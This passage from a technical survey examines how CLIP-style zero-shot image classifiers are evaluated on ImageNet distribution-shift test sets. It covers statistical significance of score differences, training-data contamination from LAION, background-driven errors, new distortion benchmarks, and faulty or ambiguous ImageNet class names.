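If two models were tested on separate samples, a difference of up to about 0.6 points between their means could easily be chance. In practice both models see the same pictures, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard picture lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged, so only the pictures that one model gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If $b$ is the share of pictures that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right, the difference in accuracy is $b - c$, with standard error

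$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose two methods have nearly equal accuracy, and on 10% of the pictures in each set one is right and the other is wrong. The standard error of the difference between their four-set means is then 0.13 points, compared with 0.29 if each method were tested on a separate sample, so a difference of about 0.26 points would be significant. The 10% is made up for this example. Papers seldom publish the actual share, but anyone who has saved both models' predictions can count it.

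TPT's gain of 2.7 points over zero-shot CLIP is far outside this range. The four best methods in Vempati and colleagues' ranking are within 0.15 points of each other, at 60.75%, 60.75%, 60.71% and 60.60%. Sampling error could account for their order unless the methods gave almost identical answers.

These calculations treat the pictures as independent, but the mirrored sketches and the drawings that ImageNet-R shares with ImageNet-Sketch are not. The true error is therefore probably somewhat larger.

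How a method is run can matter much more than the choice of pictures. Vempati and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested several of the same methods on the same four sets with the same CLIP model:

| Method | Four-set mean, Vempati and colleagues | Four-set mean, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.20% | 57.20% |
| TPT | 59.94% | 59.91% |
| TPS | 60.60% | 63.01% |
| C-TPT | 58.96% | 55.62% |
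| R-TPT | 56.30% | 59.63% |

C-TPT beats R-TPT by 2.7 points in one paper and loses to it by 4.0 points in the other. Both papers use the same images, so the difference must come from the code, the settings or the prompts. Huang and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate could shift accuracy by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 points for TPS.

Published scores for zero-shot CLIP vary. The per-set figures in *The Geometry of Robustness* average 59.5% over the four sets for ViT-B/16, 2.3 points above the table's 57.2%, probably because the prompts differ. For example, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses "This is a sketch of a" for ImageNet-Sketch and "This is an artistic rendering of" for ImageNet-R. These prompts describe the kind of picture being classified, which a user may not know in advance. A gain of one or two points over a baseline copied from another paper is therefore weak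 evidence of improvement unless both papers used the same prompts.

### Why the mean persists, and what could replace it

The four-set mean takes little compute to measure, because a zero-shot model needs no training and the sets together contain fewer than 100,000 pictures. Scores are also comparable over time. In 2026, two teams both got 57.20% for a CLIP model from 2021. Averaging reduces sampling error, and a single number makes it easier to choose between dozens of versions of a method. For large improvements, such as the one from CLIP to SigLIP 2, scores rise on all four sets and the mean is a fair summary.

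Reporting results for each set keeps this comparability and adds only a few columns, which most papers already print. A reader can then check whether one model is at least as good as another on every set, in which case no choice of weights can reverse their order. If each model does better on some sets, the order depends on the weights, and the reader may not want the equal weights that the mean uses. For example, someone building a wildlife app has little use for high accuracy on pictures of embroidery.

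Ranking methods by their worst set would prevent a large gain on one set from hiding a failure on another. In Huang and colleagues' results, this would put DPE first, with 50.8% on its worst set, ahead of TPS with 50.3%. But the worst set is often ImageNet-Sketch, which has 1,000 candidate classes and less carefully checked labels, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean that sketches are the model's greatest weakness.

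Effective robustness would remove most of the credit a model gets for ImageNet accuracy alone, including the credit it gets again on ImageNet-V2, which nearly repeats ImageNet. But nearly every CLIP model is above the usual baseline, which is fitted to ImageNet classifiers, so the measure does little to distinguish CLIP models from one another. A baseline fitted to zero-shot models would distinguish them better, though it would still depend on which models were included.

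None of these measures shows which classes a model fails on. Sharma and Dutta (2026) examined this in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* using conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes instead of one answer. They used ImageNet pictures to make the sets just large enough to contain the right class 90% of the time, then applied the same rule to ImageNet-Sketch. The sets contained the right class for about 86% of sketches overall, but for less than 70% in 10% to 12% of the classes and for none in the worst class. With 50 sketches per class, a class with a true rate of 90% would almost never fall below 70% by chance.

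Coverage of this kind is more lenient than accuracy, but the two were closely related across classes (a rank correlation of about 0.7). A class's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was almost unrelated to its coverage on sketches (0.14 for CLIP). Finding the weak classes therefore requires enough labelled pictures of the new kind in each class. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 per class and ImageNet-R about 150, but ImageNet-V2 has only ten.

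## Whether the test sets are still out-of-distribution, 2021 to 2026

ImageNet's training set contains few sketches or paintings, but the web has plenty of both. A model trained on web pictures may have learned from millions of sketches before it is tested on ImageNet-Sketch, so its score there may be little more than in-distribution accuracy. The narrow form of this objection is that the training data contains copies of the test pictures, and the broad form is that it contains many other pictures of the same kind. The evidence for the broad form is much stronger.

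### Copies of the test pictures

In 2021, CLIP's developers trained a duplicate detector to look for copies of test images in CLIP's training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) reports that they found overlap of up to 21.5% between the training data and the test datasets, except for synthetic datasets and those newer than the training data, such as ObjectNet. Ramos and colleagues note that developers who audit their own models this way often conclude that the effect on scores is minimal.

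Outside researchers cannot search CLIP's own training data, so they use LAION-400M, a public collection of about the same size. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M and ImageNet's training set separately for the closest match to each test picture. They measured similarity as the cosine between two pictures' embeddings from a CLIP image encoder, and counted the pictures as near duplicates if the distance between their embeddings was below 0.05.

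| Test set | Near duplicates in ImageNet's training set | Near duplicates in LAION-400M | Closest match is in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 2.67% | 0.14% | 16.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.10% | 0.24% | 39.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.13% | 0.07% | 47.4% |
| ObjectNet | None | None | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35% | 0.99% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04% | 3.1% | 97.9% |

LAION-400M has about 300 times as many images as ImageNet's training set, so it would often contain the closer match to a test image even if both held the same kinds of pictures. Yet 83% of ImageNet validation images have their closest match in ImageNet's training set, compared with 2% of ImageNet-Sketch images. In this sense, ImageNet-Sketch is more familiar than the validation set to a model trained on LAION-400M.

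Copies of test images in the training data alone can explain very little of CLIP's score on ImageNet-Sketch. Even if a model got every duplicated sketch right only because it had seen a copy, the copies would add at most 3.1 points to its accuracy. A small CLIP model trained on LAION-400M scores 49.4% on this test set, about 22 points more than a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet.

The number of copies depends heavily on the detector. Ramos and colleagues used a different CLIP encoder and found 4.64% of ImageNet's test images in LAION, far above the 0.14% that Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues had found for the validation set. They separated identical pictures (a cosine similarity of at least 0.98) from nearly identical ones (0.95 to 0.98) and measured how well a LAION-trained CLIP model did on each group of validation images:

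| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.2% |
| Identical picture in LAION | 271 | 60.2% |
| Nearly identical picture in LAION | 2,281 | 67.7% |
| All except the nearly identical ones | 47,719 | 53.5% |

The 6-point gain on identical pictures is only about twice its standard error, because there are so few of them. The gain on nearly identical pictures is far too large to be chance, but its cause is uncertain. Pictures that appear on the web in several versions may be clearer or more typical, so a model might classify them more accurately even without having trained on them. Whatever the cause, leaving these pictures out lowers the overall score by only 0.6 points.

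A copy of a test image in the training data can also lower accuracy. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with an identical copy in the training set, 778 of them with a different label there. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 got 29% of those 778 right, compared with 80% of all validation images, presumably because it had learned the label on the training copy.

### Removing the closest matches

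Training pictures can closely resemble test pictures without being copies of them. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch rises steadily with the similarity between a sketch and its closest match in LAION, from 35% for sketches with no close match (a similarity of 0.38) to 69% for those with a duplicate. As with the comparison for nearly identical pictures, the similarity may not be the cause of the higher accuracy, since a typical drawing of a cat is both common on the web and easy to recognise.

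Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues therefore removed pictures from the training data and trained new CLIP models from scratch. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with duplicates removed, and took out 50, 100 or 150 million pictures. Removing the pictures most similar to a test set lowered accuracy on that set much faster than removing pictures at random. Removing the 100 million pictures least similar to all six test sets, half of the data, left average accuracy unchanged at 50.7%.

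The team also tested the models on MNIST's handwritten digits and SVHN's house numbers, to check whether the removed pictures were useful only because they were good training material in general. Removing the pictures most like ImageNet's raised accuracy on these sets in several cases, so those pictures were not better for every task.

The main experiment removed far fewer pictures. It asked how CLIP would do if its training data were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's is. Write $s(t, x)$ for the similarity of test picture $t$ and training picture $x$. The closest match to $t$ in ImageNet's training set has the similarity

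$$s_{\text{IN}}(t) = \max_{x \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x)$$

The collection of these values over a whole test set is what the paper calls the similarity gap. To give LAION the same gap, the team deleted every LAION picture $x$ for which

$$s(t, x) > s_{\text{IN}}(t) \quad \text{for at least one test picture } t$$

Suppose a test sketch shows a whippet, and the most similar picture in ImageNet is a photograph with a similarity of 0.6 (an invented figure). The team would delete every LAION picture whose similarity to that sketch is above 0.6, which would include most other sketches of whippets. A sketch of a teapot would stay, unless it was too similar to another test picture.

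They also added ImageNet's training pictures to LAION, with captions of the form "a photo of a" and the class name, so that the closest permitted match was present in both datasets. Matching LAION to ImageNet for all six test sets at once removed 12.4 million pictures, about 6% of the total. The results for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder were:

| Test set | Before pruning | After pruning | Change (points) |
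|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 68.66% | 68.05% | -0.61 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.70% | 58.61% | -1.09 |
| ImageNet-A | 23.33% | 22.15% | -1.18 |
| ObjectNet | 43.99% | 44.39% | +0.40 |
| ImageNet-R | 72.90% | 67.88% | -5.02 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.21% | 44.12% | -6.09 |

The average over the six falls by 2.3 points, but only the losses on renditions and sketches are clearly larger than the variation between training runs. ObjectNet accuracy, for example, varied from 43.7% to 45.3% across models trained on almost the same data.

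CLIP kept most of its advantage on sketches when the team removed only the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from LAION. The model trained on the pruned data scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, while the team would expect about 14% from an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. That lead of about 31 points was down from about 36 before pruning. The team concluded that close matches contribute to CLIP's performance but that something else in the data matters more.

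The pruning equalised only the closest match to each test picture. LAION still had 8.9 million pictures just below the limit for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues also acknowledged that many sketches remained in the data, and left open whether CLIP can combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. They did not try to remove all sketches because they saw no clear way to decide what counts as one (a tattoo, for instance, or a small drawing on a mug).

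### Removing a whole style

A year later, much the same team found a way to draw that line. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contains close matches to particular test pictures, from domain contamination, where it contains other pictures in the same style. Their 2023 experiment had dealt only with the former. They proceeded as follows:

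1. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve ImageNet and DomainNet test sets. A picture with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and one with flat or simplified texture as a rendition. Collages, pictures of text and other unclear cases went into a third group, "ambiguous".
2. They trained classifiers to make the same distinction, and set them to be strict: 98% of the pictures that a classifier called natural, or called a rendition, had to be so.
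3. They applied the classifiers to LAION-200M. This gave them LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. They left out everything the strict classifiers could not place.
4. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, because several contained pictures of the wrong kind. At least 5% of ImageNet-R, for example, is natural images.

The classifiers also made it possible to check the pruned dataset from 2023. Renditions make up at least 7.9% of LAION-200M and at least 6.4% of the pruned version (more than 11 million pictures), compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The pruning removed the renditions closest to the test pictures but left most of the others.

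The team then trained CLIP models on 57 million pictures each, varying only the mix of photographs and renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. The test photographs come from ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and DomainNet, and the test renditions come from ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five of DomainNet's styles.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
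|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million photographs, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions falls by more than half when the training data contains none, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. The second row is the best comparison with the first, because a random LAION sample also contains many ambiguous pictures. The photograph-only model scored 22.0% on renditions in the original, uncleaned test sets, about four points higher than in the cleaned sets, probably because it recognised the photographs mixed in with the renditions.

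The two papers' results are compatible because they address different questions. The 2023 experiment found that CLIP's training data does not need to include sketches very similar to those in the test, but it does need to include many renditions of some kind. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues say that their later result directly challenges their earlier paper, and it does undercut the earlier suggestion that CLIP had learned to generalise across large shifts. The earlier scores remain valid, but the model that produced them had trained on millions of drawings.

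Training on photographs still helps models recognize renditions to some extent. A model trained on 57 million photographs and almost no drawings classifies 17.8% of renditions correctly, well above chance. In other experiments, models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Kempf and colleagues found that learning one kind of rendition also helps with others.

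These models were small, and the largest training set had 57 million pictures, compared with 400 million for the original CLIP and billions for some later models. The relative loss was much the same from 4 million pictures to 57 million, so the team expected a similar loss at larger scales. The extrapolation is reasonable, but nobody can run the experiment on OpenAI's data, and a model trained on far more photographs might learn more about shape.

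On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, CLIP models trained only on LAION's photographs had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION. Drawings in the training data therefore explain CLIP's scores on two of the five test sets but have little effect on its scores on the other three. CLIP's training photographs could cover ObjectNet's odd angles better than ImageNet's photographs do. Testing that would require removing such photographs from LAION, and the team had noted in 2023 that there is no obvious boundary for filtering out images like those in ImageNet-A.

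### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

A test set can also be too easy for web-trained models because its builders designed it around the weaknesses of other models. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the ImageNet variants mostly test for shortcuts that ImageNet classifiers learned. CLIP was trained on different data and may have learned different shortcuts, which those sets would not detect. The argument fits ImageNet-A best, because its builders used ImageNet classifiers to filter it.

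To find CLIP's own shortcuts they built CounterAnimal:

1. They collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs per animal from iNaturalist, using animal names from ImageNet's class list, and removed unclear ones by hand.
2. They labelled the background of each photograph, choosing from a list that includes snow, grass, water, sky and road.
3. They ran a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 encoder, trained on LAION-400M, on all the photographs, with ImageNet's 1,000 class names as candidates.
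4. They kept the animals for which accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. Photographs with the best background became the "easy" group and those with the worst the "hard" group.

The resulting set covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

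This model lost 30.2 points over all 45 animals, but part of that drop is built in because the model was also used to choose the groups. A ResNet-50's low score on ImageNet-A was partly built in for the same reason. Other CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, lost between 9 and 24 points. ImageNet classifiers lost between 8 and 20, and Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to these shifts than CLIP.

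The size of that advantage depends on the comparison. The ImageNet classifiers are mostly more accurate on the easy photographs too, and a more accurate model usually loses less. Pairs with nearly the same easy accuracy give a fairer picture:

| CLIP model (training data) | Easy | Hard | ImageNet classifier | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1% | 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
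| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.2% | 66.3% | ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

In these pairs, the ImageNet classifiers lead by at most five points on the hard photographs, and in one pair CLIP is slightly ahead. This is weak evidence that CLIP is worse with unusual backgrounds, but better evidence that its large advantage on the ImageNet variants does not carry over to a shift chosen with CLIP in mind.

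Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered data lost less accuracy on CounterAnimal, but adding more web data did not reliably help. CLIP's training objective does not specify which part of a picture the caption describes, and Wang, Lin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with linear encoders, that a model trained with this objective will learn a background that is strongly correlated with the caption.

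Later work questions whether the backgrounds cause the errors. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that separates the object from its surroundings. For two of them, the gap between the groups stayed at around 10% and 6% with or without the method, so background cues cannot fully explain it. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors to differences in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species. Both explanations are plausible for wildlife photographs, since a vulture in the sky has its wings spread and one in a tree has them folded. *SwordBench* (2026), which still uses the dataset, describes CLIP as partly relying on the background.

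*From What to How* (2025) looked inside CLIP for components that contribute unusually strongly to a class. It tested whether models could tell real members of an ImageNet class from misleading pictures, including 50 cases in which ImageNet classifiers rely on a spurious cue. CLIP was better than linear classifiers at resisting them, but worse with ambiguous names and with writing in the picture. The spurious cues were already known from ImageNet, so CLIP's good result on them is compatible with Wang, Lin and colleagues' argument.

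### New tests for web-trained models

If the web covers every common style, a test for web-trained models needs pictures that hardly exist there. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, made such pictures artificially. Their dataset is meant to replace ImageNet-C, whose distortions are common on the web. They took ImageNet validation images from 285 classes, grouped them into 16 superclasses such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", and applied six distortions at five strengths each:

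- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small picture of a similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and displaces the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other pictures.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much brighter or darker.

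With 273 pictures per superclass, this comes to 131,040 test images. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Average accuracy over all strengths was as follows (in %, with chance at about 6%):

| | Overall | Mosaic | Glitched | Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
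| EVA-G, the best model | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| ViT-H, CLIP training on LAION | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 51.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |

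The gap between the ResNet-50 and the large models is good evidence that scale or web data helps even with distortions that are rare on the web. People still did better than the best models on mosaics and glitched pictures, but the best models did much better on covered objects and altered brightness. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each distortion, and "best person" combines the best scores of different people.

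A model may score well without recognising the object. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models then guess from the visible background. Models' mistakes agreed only modestly with people's, which also suggests that models and people use different cues.

The scoring rule may understate the models' accuracy. Li and colleagues give each superclass the average probability of its member classes, which penalises a large superclass when the model assigns a high probability to only one member. This matters little for undistorted pictures, on which the ViT-H reached 99.8%, but it could matter when a distortion lowers the model's confidence.

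To check that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, the team trained the ViT-H further on pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the pictures contain enough information for much better scores. The experiment also confirms that LAION-C will stop testing unfamiliar distortions once developers train on them.

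Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They easily found LAION images with distortions like those in ImageNet-C. Models also score lower on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Finally, the FID, a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The lower scores are the weakest evidence of the three, because a test can be hard even when its images resemble web data.

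LAION-C cannot replace the five natural test sets, because robustness to synthetic shifts generally predicts robustness to natural ones poorly. Most of the models in the comparison had also been trained further on ImageNet, so only the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50.2%) are zero-shot.

ImageNet-Hard, a test set from 2023, collects images from ImageNet and its variants that classifiers still get wrong even when allowed to zoom in on the most helpful part. Because it contains no new pictures, any overlap between the older sets and web data carries over to it.

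### Does coverage count as generalization?

One can accept all of this evidence and still defend CLIP's scores. Someone who needs a program to recognise sketches has no reason to prefer one that learned without seeing any, and training on a broad range of pictures is a practical way to produce such a program. People have also seen countless drawings before a researcher asks them to name one. On this view, training on web images has made useful progress by turning a difficult shift into an ordinary one.

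Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues reply that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization". They are concerned with what can be predicted from a score. An ImageNet classifier's accuracy on sketches was evidence of how it would handle kinds of picture absent from its training, but if a model has trained on sketches, the same accuracy is evidence only of how it handles sketches and perhaps similar drawings. CLIP's poor score on MNIST's digits shows that a model trained on web-scale data can still do badly on images that data does not cover.

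The defence holds for claims about accuracy on sketches, but it fails when a paper uses the same score to claim robustness to unfamiliar pictures. Many papers do this when they call a mean over four sets an "OOD average". Two of the four are ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, and the label fits these two least well when the model was trained on unfiltered web data. The label fits ObjectNet better, because ObjectNet has no near duplicates in LAION-400M and CLIP's advantage on it does not depend on drawings, but the four-set mean leaves it out.

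## Ambiguous class names and faulty labels, 2021 to 2026

An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns its classes from labelled pictures, so renaming the class "whippet" to "teapot" would not change which class it picks. A zero-shot classifier builds its class vectors from the names and has no labelled pictures to make up for a bad name. If web captions mostly use a name for something else, the vector will match pictures of the wrong thing. If two classes have the same name, they have the same vector and tie on every picture. A program that always breaks such ties in favour of the first class will get every picture of the second one wrong.

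### Kinds of fault

WordNet gives a definition with each synset, but a zero-shot classifier normally gets only the name. Kisel and colleagues and Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, describe several ways in which the names fail:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| One word for two classes | "Crane" is a bird and a machine. "Maillot" means tights for dancers in one class and a one-piece swimsuit in another. |
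| Two classes for one thing | "Sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook" |
| A class inside another | Indian and African elephants are also "tuskers". |
| A name that is too broad | Most pictures of "balloon" show hot-air balloons, and CLIP labels them "airship". |
| An unfamiliar or technical name | "Sorrel" means a horse of a certain colour, but the word usually refers to a plant. |

Some of these faults arose while the dataset was being built. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the pictures in that class show ordinary sunglasses. The rule against ancestor classes also did not prevent overlaps, such as between "tusker" and the elephant classes.

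Kisel and colleagues ran an OpenCLIP model on ImageNet's training pictures for two groups of confusing classes:

| ImageNet label | OpenCLIP's answers |
|---|---|
| Laptop | Laptop 35.8%, notebook 44.6%, other 19.6% |
| Notebook | Laptop 17.2%, notebook 65.8%, other 17.0% |
| Tabby cat | Tabby 76.4%, tiger cat 8.5%, other 15.1% |
| Tiger cat | Tabby 57.2%, tiger cat 6.9%, tiger 23.8%, other 12.1% |

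The model's average accuracy on the two computer classes is 50.8%, about what random guessing between the two would give. If either name counted as correct for both classes, the average would be 81.7%.

The "tiger cat" class has an ambiguous name and faulty labels. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, so most tiger cats are also tabbies. In everyday English the name also refers to South American wildcats. Some of the pictures in the class show these wildcats, and others show tigers. The model correctly classifies 99.2% of the pictures in the separate "tiger" class, so Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as an estimate of the share of "tiger cat" pictures that show tigers.

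They found 151 problem classes in 48 groups. OpenCLIP's accuracy is 73.5% on the validation images of these classes and 86.6% on those of the other 849. If it did as well on the problem classes as on the rest, its ImageNet accuracy would be two percentage points higher.

Some errors come from the text encoder, not from overlapping concepts. Feuer and colleagues found that CLIP struggles to separate short names with similar beginnings, such as "quail", "quilt" and "quill", and does badly on names that begin with a misleading common word, such as "night snake". Ge and colleagues report that, of all 1,000 class names, "fig" has the highest average similarity to ImageNet's pictures. They suspect that captions often use "fig" as short for "figure", so CLIP associates the word with many kinds of illustration.

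### Editing the names by hand

CLIP's developers wrote their own version of the 1,000 names. According to OpenAI's *Prompts for Image Classification*, a single notebook contains the prompts for ImageNet and for the other test sets in the 2020 testbed, so the edits can affect scores on the shifted sets too. Kisel and colleagues measured the effect for each class with OpenCLIP. These five classes gained most:

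| ImageNet's name | Accuracy | OpenAI's name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| redbone | 0% | Redbone Coonhound | 78% |
| rock beauty, Holocanthus tricolor | 22% | rock beauty fish | 96% |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |

Both columns use the same pictures and image encoder, so a score of 0% for "sorrel" is not evidence that the model cannot recognise a sorrel horse. The gains on these five classes add only about 0.4 points to ImageNet accuracy because the test has 1,000 classes.

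The edited list still has faults. Feuer and colleagues found that it contains "missile" twice and "sunglasses" twice, which makes ties certain.

Kisel and colleagues improved some names further by trial and error. Replacing "coffeemaker" with "coffeepot" raised accuracy on that class from 48% to 84%. It also raised accuracy on "espresso machine" from 50% to 72%, because fewer espresso machine pictures were misclassified as "coffeepot" than had been as "coffeemaker". Replacing "canoe" with "kayak" raised accuracy from 48% to 100%, since all the validation pictures in that class show kayaks.

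The "kayak" edit fits the class name to a labeling error in the validation set, so it would probably lower accuracy on a shifted set where the images labeled "canoe" show canoes. Editing names while checking validation accuracy is also a mild form of adaptive overfitting, even though the model's weights stay fixed.

*Learning To Name Classes for Vision and Language Models* (2023) automates class naming. It keeps the trained model fixed and learns a new word embedding for each class from labelled images. This avoids the search for good English words, but the resulting classifier is no longer zero-shot because it has been trained on the task.

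### Adding parents and children from WordNet

Ge and colleagues noticed that a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 encoder had a top-1 accuracy of 64.2% on ImageNet but a top-5 accuracy of 89.4%. For about a quarter of the pictures, 12,605 in all, the right class was among the five highest-scoring ones but was not first. Some of these pictures show several objects, but many of the errors came from the names. CLIP assigned 96% of "tusker" pictures to other elephant classes, for instance, and 91% of "screw" pictures to "metal nail". (ImageNet's own name for the second class is "nail", so the team seems to have started from OpenAI's edited list.)

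Their repair changes the names only for pictures on which CLIP's answer is unstable:

1. Classify the picture with the bare class names, with the first 40 of OpenAI's 80 prompt templates, with the last 40, and with all 80. Also classify a mirrored copy.
2. If any of these changes the answer, treat the picture as uncertain.
3. For an uncertain picture, take the five highest-scoring classes. Look up each one's parent and children in WordNet.
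4. Write new names of the form "hot-air balloon which is a kind of balloon", and give each class the highest score among its new names.
5. Output the class with the highest new score.

If class $c$ has the parent $p(c)$ and the children $c_1, \ldots, c_r$, and $[a; b]$ stands for a name that combines $a$ and $b$, the new score is

$$s'_c(x) = \max\big\{s(x, [c; p(c)]),\; s(x, [c_1; p(c)]),\; \ldots,\; s(x, [c_r; p(c)])\big\}$$

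This takes the highest score among a class's names, so it favours classes with many children. Ge and colleagues also had to remove WordNet entries that were too abstract, such as "physical entity", or too rare in captions, such as "anthozoan", the parent of "sea anemone".

The method raised accuracy on the uncertain ImageNet pictures from 21.6% to 38.7%. Whether it adds anything to ordinary zero-shot classification depends on the prompts in the comparison:

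| Test set | Bare names | With WordNet names | 80 templates | 80 templates with WordNet names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.18% | 67.78% | 68.48% | 68.86% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.06% | 61.07% | 62.02% | 62.00% |
| ImageNet-R | 56.88% | 59.46% | 60.21% | 60.62% |
| ImageNet-A | 26.12% | 29.23% | 30.59% | 31.07% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 44.71% | 47.28% | 48.52% | 48.26% |

Using WordNet raises accuracy by 2.6 to 3.6 points over bare names. Averaging over OpenAI's 80 templates without WordNet gives higher accuracy on every set, but requires more text embeddings than the WordNet method. Adding WordNet to the templates changes accuracy by less than half a point, and lowers it slightly on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch.

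### Matching captions to classes

Researchers face the same ambiguity when they build labelled data from captioned pictures, because they have to decide which class each caption describes. The string search used by Fang and colleagues gives the label "church" to a picture with a caption about Muchelney church. Feuer and colleagues' extension of this method, subset matching, needs a list of accepted terms for each class and a rule for captions that match several classes.

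String matching fails when a word has a more common meaning on the web. WordNet lists "puma" as a synonym of "cougar", but most captions with the word "puma" are about the sportswear brand. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, dealt with this by using the definitions as well. They built LAIONet, a set of web pictures with ImageNet's classes, from the captions in LAION-400M:

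1. They kept pictures whose caption contains at least one of the words in an ImageNet synset. This left 21 million of the 400 million.
2. They joined each synset's name and definition into one text and computed its similarity to the caption with CLIP's text encoder. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.82, because a higher limit would have lost many classes.
3. They removed pictures that matched more than one class and those that LAION marks as unsafe.
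4. They removed pictures in which the class name appears as writing, since the caption might describe the writing and not an object.

LAIONet has 822,000 pictures in 915 classes. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 points lower on LAIONet than on ImageNet when every class had equal weight. When classes were weighted by their number of pictures, accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to the way ImageNet's builders chose pictures. Mechanical Turk workers saw each picture before accepting it, and they may have preferred typical views. A caption contains much less information than the picture itself, so choosing by caption keeps more of the variety. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures resembled one another significantly less than ImageNet's. ImageNet-V2 also supports this explanation. Of its three versions, MatchedFrequency has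 the pictures that workers agreed on least, and it is the most like LAIONet. Most models also lose about as much accuracy on MatchedFrequency as on LAIONet.

Wrong matches probably account for a small part of the drop. For example, ImageNet's "brass" class means a memorial plate, while LAIONet's covers brass in a broader sense. Shirali and Hardt say that such classes are few and hardly affect the average. The drop also appeared in their other versions of the dataset, which suggests that it does not depend on one matching rule. It was 10 to 15 points when they replaced CLIP's text encoder with MPNet, a language model trained without pictures, and 7 to 10 points when they kept only the 50 best-matching captions per class.

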